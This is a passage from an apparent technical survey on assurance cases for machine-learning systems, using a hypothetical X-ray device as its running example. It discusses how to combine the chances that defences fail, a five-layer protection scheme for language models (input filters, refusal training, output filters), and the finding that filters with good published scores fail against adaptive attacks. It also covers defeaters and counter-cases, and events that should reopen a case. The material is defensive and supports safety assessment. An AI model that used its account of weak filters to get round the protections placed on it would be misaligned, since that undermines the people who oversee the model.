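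The error can be larger when a developer multiplies the chances that successive defences fail. Suppose an attack must get past both the image signatures and the model's own resistance, and each has a 10% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail. But an intruder who controls the device's computer could switch off the signature check and read the model file. If the two defences always failed together, the chance that both fail would be 10%.

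When several claims must all be true, adding the doubts about them is safer than multiplying the confidence in each. With five branches and a 5% doubt about each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, however the branches affect one another. Multiplying gives a similar figure, about 23%, but that figure is valid only if each 5% already allows for failures in the other branches.

Simple rules for combining components can also mislead. Zhao suggests the lower of two voting models' separate scores as a conservative score for the pair, but it can be too high. For models that score 0.8 and 0.6 under attack, the rule gives 0.6. If the device raises a flag only when both models agree, and attacks fool them on different images, the combined score could be as low as 0.4. If either model can raise the flag, an attacker who wants to suppress it has to fool both, so the combined score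 is at least 0.8.

Defences interact, as attacks do, and *SoK* (2023) studies these unintended interactions. A developer who retrains the X-ray model to resist noise should therefore measure its leakage again. Interactions also limit a proposal by Locherer and colleagues to let assessors judge a case by examining its claims, arguments and evidence in isolation. This would speed up assessment, but an assessor who examined each branch separately would miss how a stolen copy of the model affects the input tests.

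### Assurance cases for language models

Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, drew two example cases in GSN. They assume a developer who builds an application around someone else's pretrained model, and they divide its protection into five layers:

1. Access controls, warnings and other measures that apply before a user submits anything
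2. Filters on the input
3. The model's own training to refuse harmful requests
4. Filters on the output
5. Help for whoever uses the output, such as a safe environment for trying out code

A further layer covers the people and tools that review these protections as attacks change, and the assurance case itself belongs there.

One of the two cases concerns models that translate computer code. Its evidence includes checks for known weaknesses and tests that the translated program still behaves like the original. The case also includes the counter-claim that attackers could exploit edge cases the protections do not cover. The other case concerns ordinary language and relies on filters that reject improbable-looking text or rephrase suspicious requests. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues suggest that code might be easier to protect because computer languages are more deterministic than ordinary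 language.

They also argue that some attacks will succeed, so a case is only as strong as the system's response to them. This is more realistic than promising that no attack will work. But their cases are illustrations without measured results, and many filters with good published scores have failed against adaptive attacks. Their definition of an attack also includes any input that accidentally causes an unintended output. This is convenient for handling incidents, but a developer should keep evidence about accidents separate from evidence about attacks.

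Habli and colleagues find that the newer safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models focus almost entirely on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and do not address any particular use. They propose a single argument in which the case for a model supports a case for the whole system. If the X-ray device later used a language model to read referral letters, its developer could not simply adopt the supplier's case. The device's case would need its own claim that no letter can remove a flag. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce this.

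### How assurance goes wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe three ways AI assurance might fail. It might address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the right ones, or communicate its claims badly.

Their account of aviation suggests that deciding which risks to address deserves the most attention. They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its builders failed to meet the specified safety requirements. The failures arose earlier, when engineers identified hazards and set the requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The equivalent for the X-ray device would be an assurance case that includes an excellent test of faint noise but omits the risk of a patch in front of the scanner.

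Bloomfield and Rushby argue that random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks provide very low confidence in a machine-learning component. They recommend surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can verify thoroughly. They also suggest communicating the assurance case through a short statement of why the system is safe and in what conditions. A hospital is more likely to protect its scanner if it reads in a one-page summary that the case depends on that protection than if the assumption is on page 140.

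They call complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, the primary hazards in assurance. A safety case seems to encourage confirmation bias, because the developer wants to sell the product, starts from the claim that it is safe and collects support for that claim. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, a danger that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod highlighted. They also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible.

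Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to put doubts into the case itself. Anyone may attach a defeater to any claim, argument or piece of evidence. By the time the case is finished, the developer must have refuted each one or accepted it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. An entry for the X-ray device might read:

- **Defeater:** The testers' search was too weak to find alterations that suppress flags.
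- **Answer:** The same attacks suppressed every flag on an unprotected model, and doubling the number of steps found no new failures.
- **Remaining doubt:** Someone may invent a better search. Proofs cover 430 of the 500 flags, so a perfect search could suppress at most 70.
- **Decision:** Not yet refuted, because 70 is far above the limit. The clinical safety manager must accept the risk in writing or stop the release.

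Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask whether a piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Suppose a device has a 50% chance of meeting its requirement, and devices that meet it pass the test 95% of the time. If the test's attacks are so weak that devices that fall short pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the device meets the requirement to only 51%. If the attacks are strong enough that devices that fall short pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%.

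Recording defeaters helps only if someone thinks of the right ones, and a developer can fill a case with doubts that are easy to answer. Independent reviewers are therefore essential. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For example, a hospital could pay a security team to argue that the X-ray device is unsafe. The hospital could also test the reviewers by hiding a few known flaws in a copy of the case, such as a test report for release 4, and counting how many they find. These measures address the concern about bias well, but evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is still lacking.

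### When to reopen the case

Certain events remove the support for part of a case, and the developer should list them in advance:

| Event | What loses its support | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every result measured on the old model | Check the new data, repeat the tests on the new release and sign it |
| A new attack | The input branch, or whichever branch the attack affects | Try the attack on the current release |
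| A supplier change | The supply-chain branch, and the test results if the device's outputs change | Check the new version and compare its answers with the old one's |
| An incident | The branch concerned, and possibly the threat model and hazard analysis | Find out how the attack worked and whether it exceeded the budget |
| A new connection, scanner or group of patients | The context of the top claim | Revise the threat model and test under the new conditions |

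AMLAS supports the first of these, because Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues likewise say that training a language model further would require new evidence about its protections.

After an incident, the attacker's methods show which part of the case was wrong. If the attacker changed pixels by 3%, exceeding the 1% budget, the threat model needs revision even if the tests were sound. If the attacker stayed within the budget, they may have found something the testers missed. A few successes do not refute a claim that allows attacks to succeed on 2 in 100 images, because the attacker may have picked images on which the attack works. But a single incident can be enough to undermine other claims. In the hypothetical incident, the detector caught only 1 of 12 altered images, so the claim that it catches 90%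 of them is no longer believable.

Developers may have to reopen an assurance case even when no attack has occurred. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of a decision-support system for prostate cancer revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its developers had to return to the hazard analysis, where AMLAS begins.

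Frequent updates make all this a lot of work, and Zhao favours more automation, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. Software can rerun tests, compare hashes and mark every claim that depends on an outdated result. But it could also give false reassurance by running old attacks on an updated model and reporting a pass, so a person still has to decide whether the attacks are good enough. The developer should also set a date on which the case expires unless someone has reviewed it, because attackers can improve even when none of the listed events occurs.
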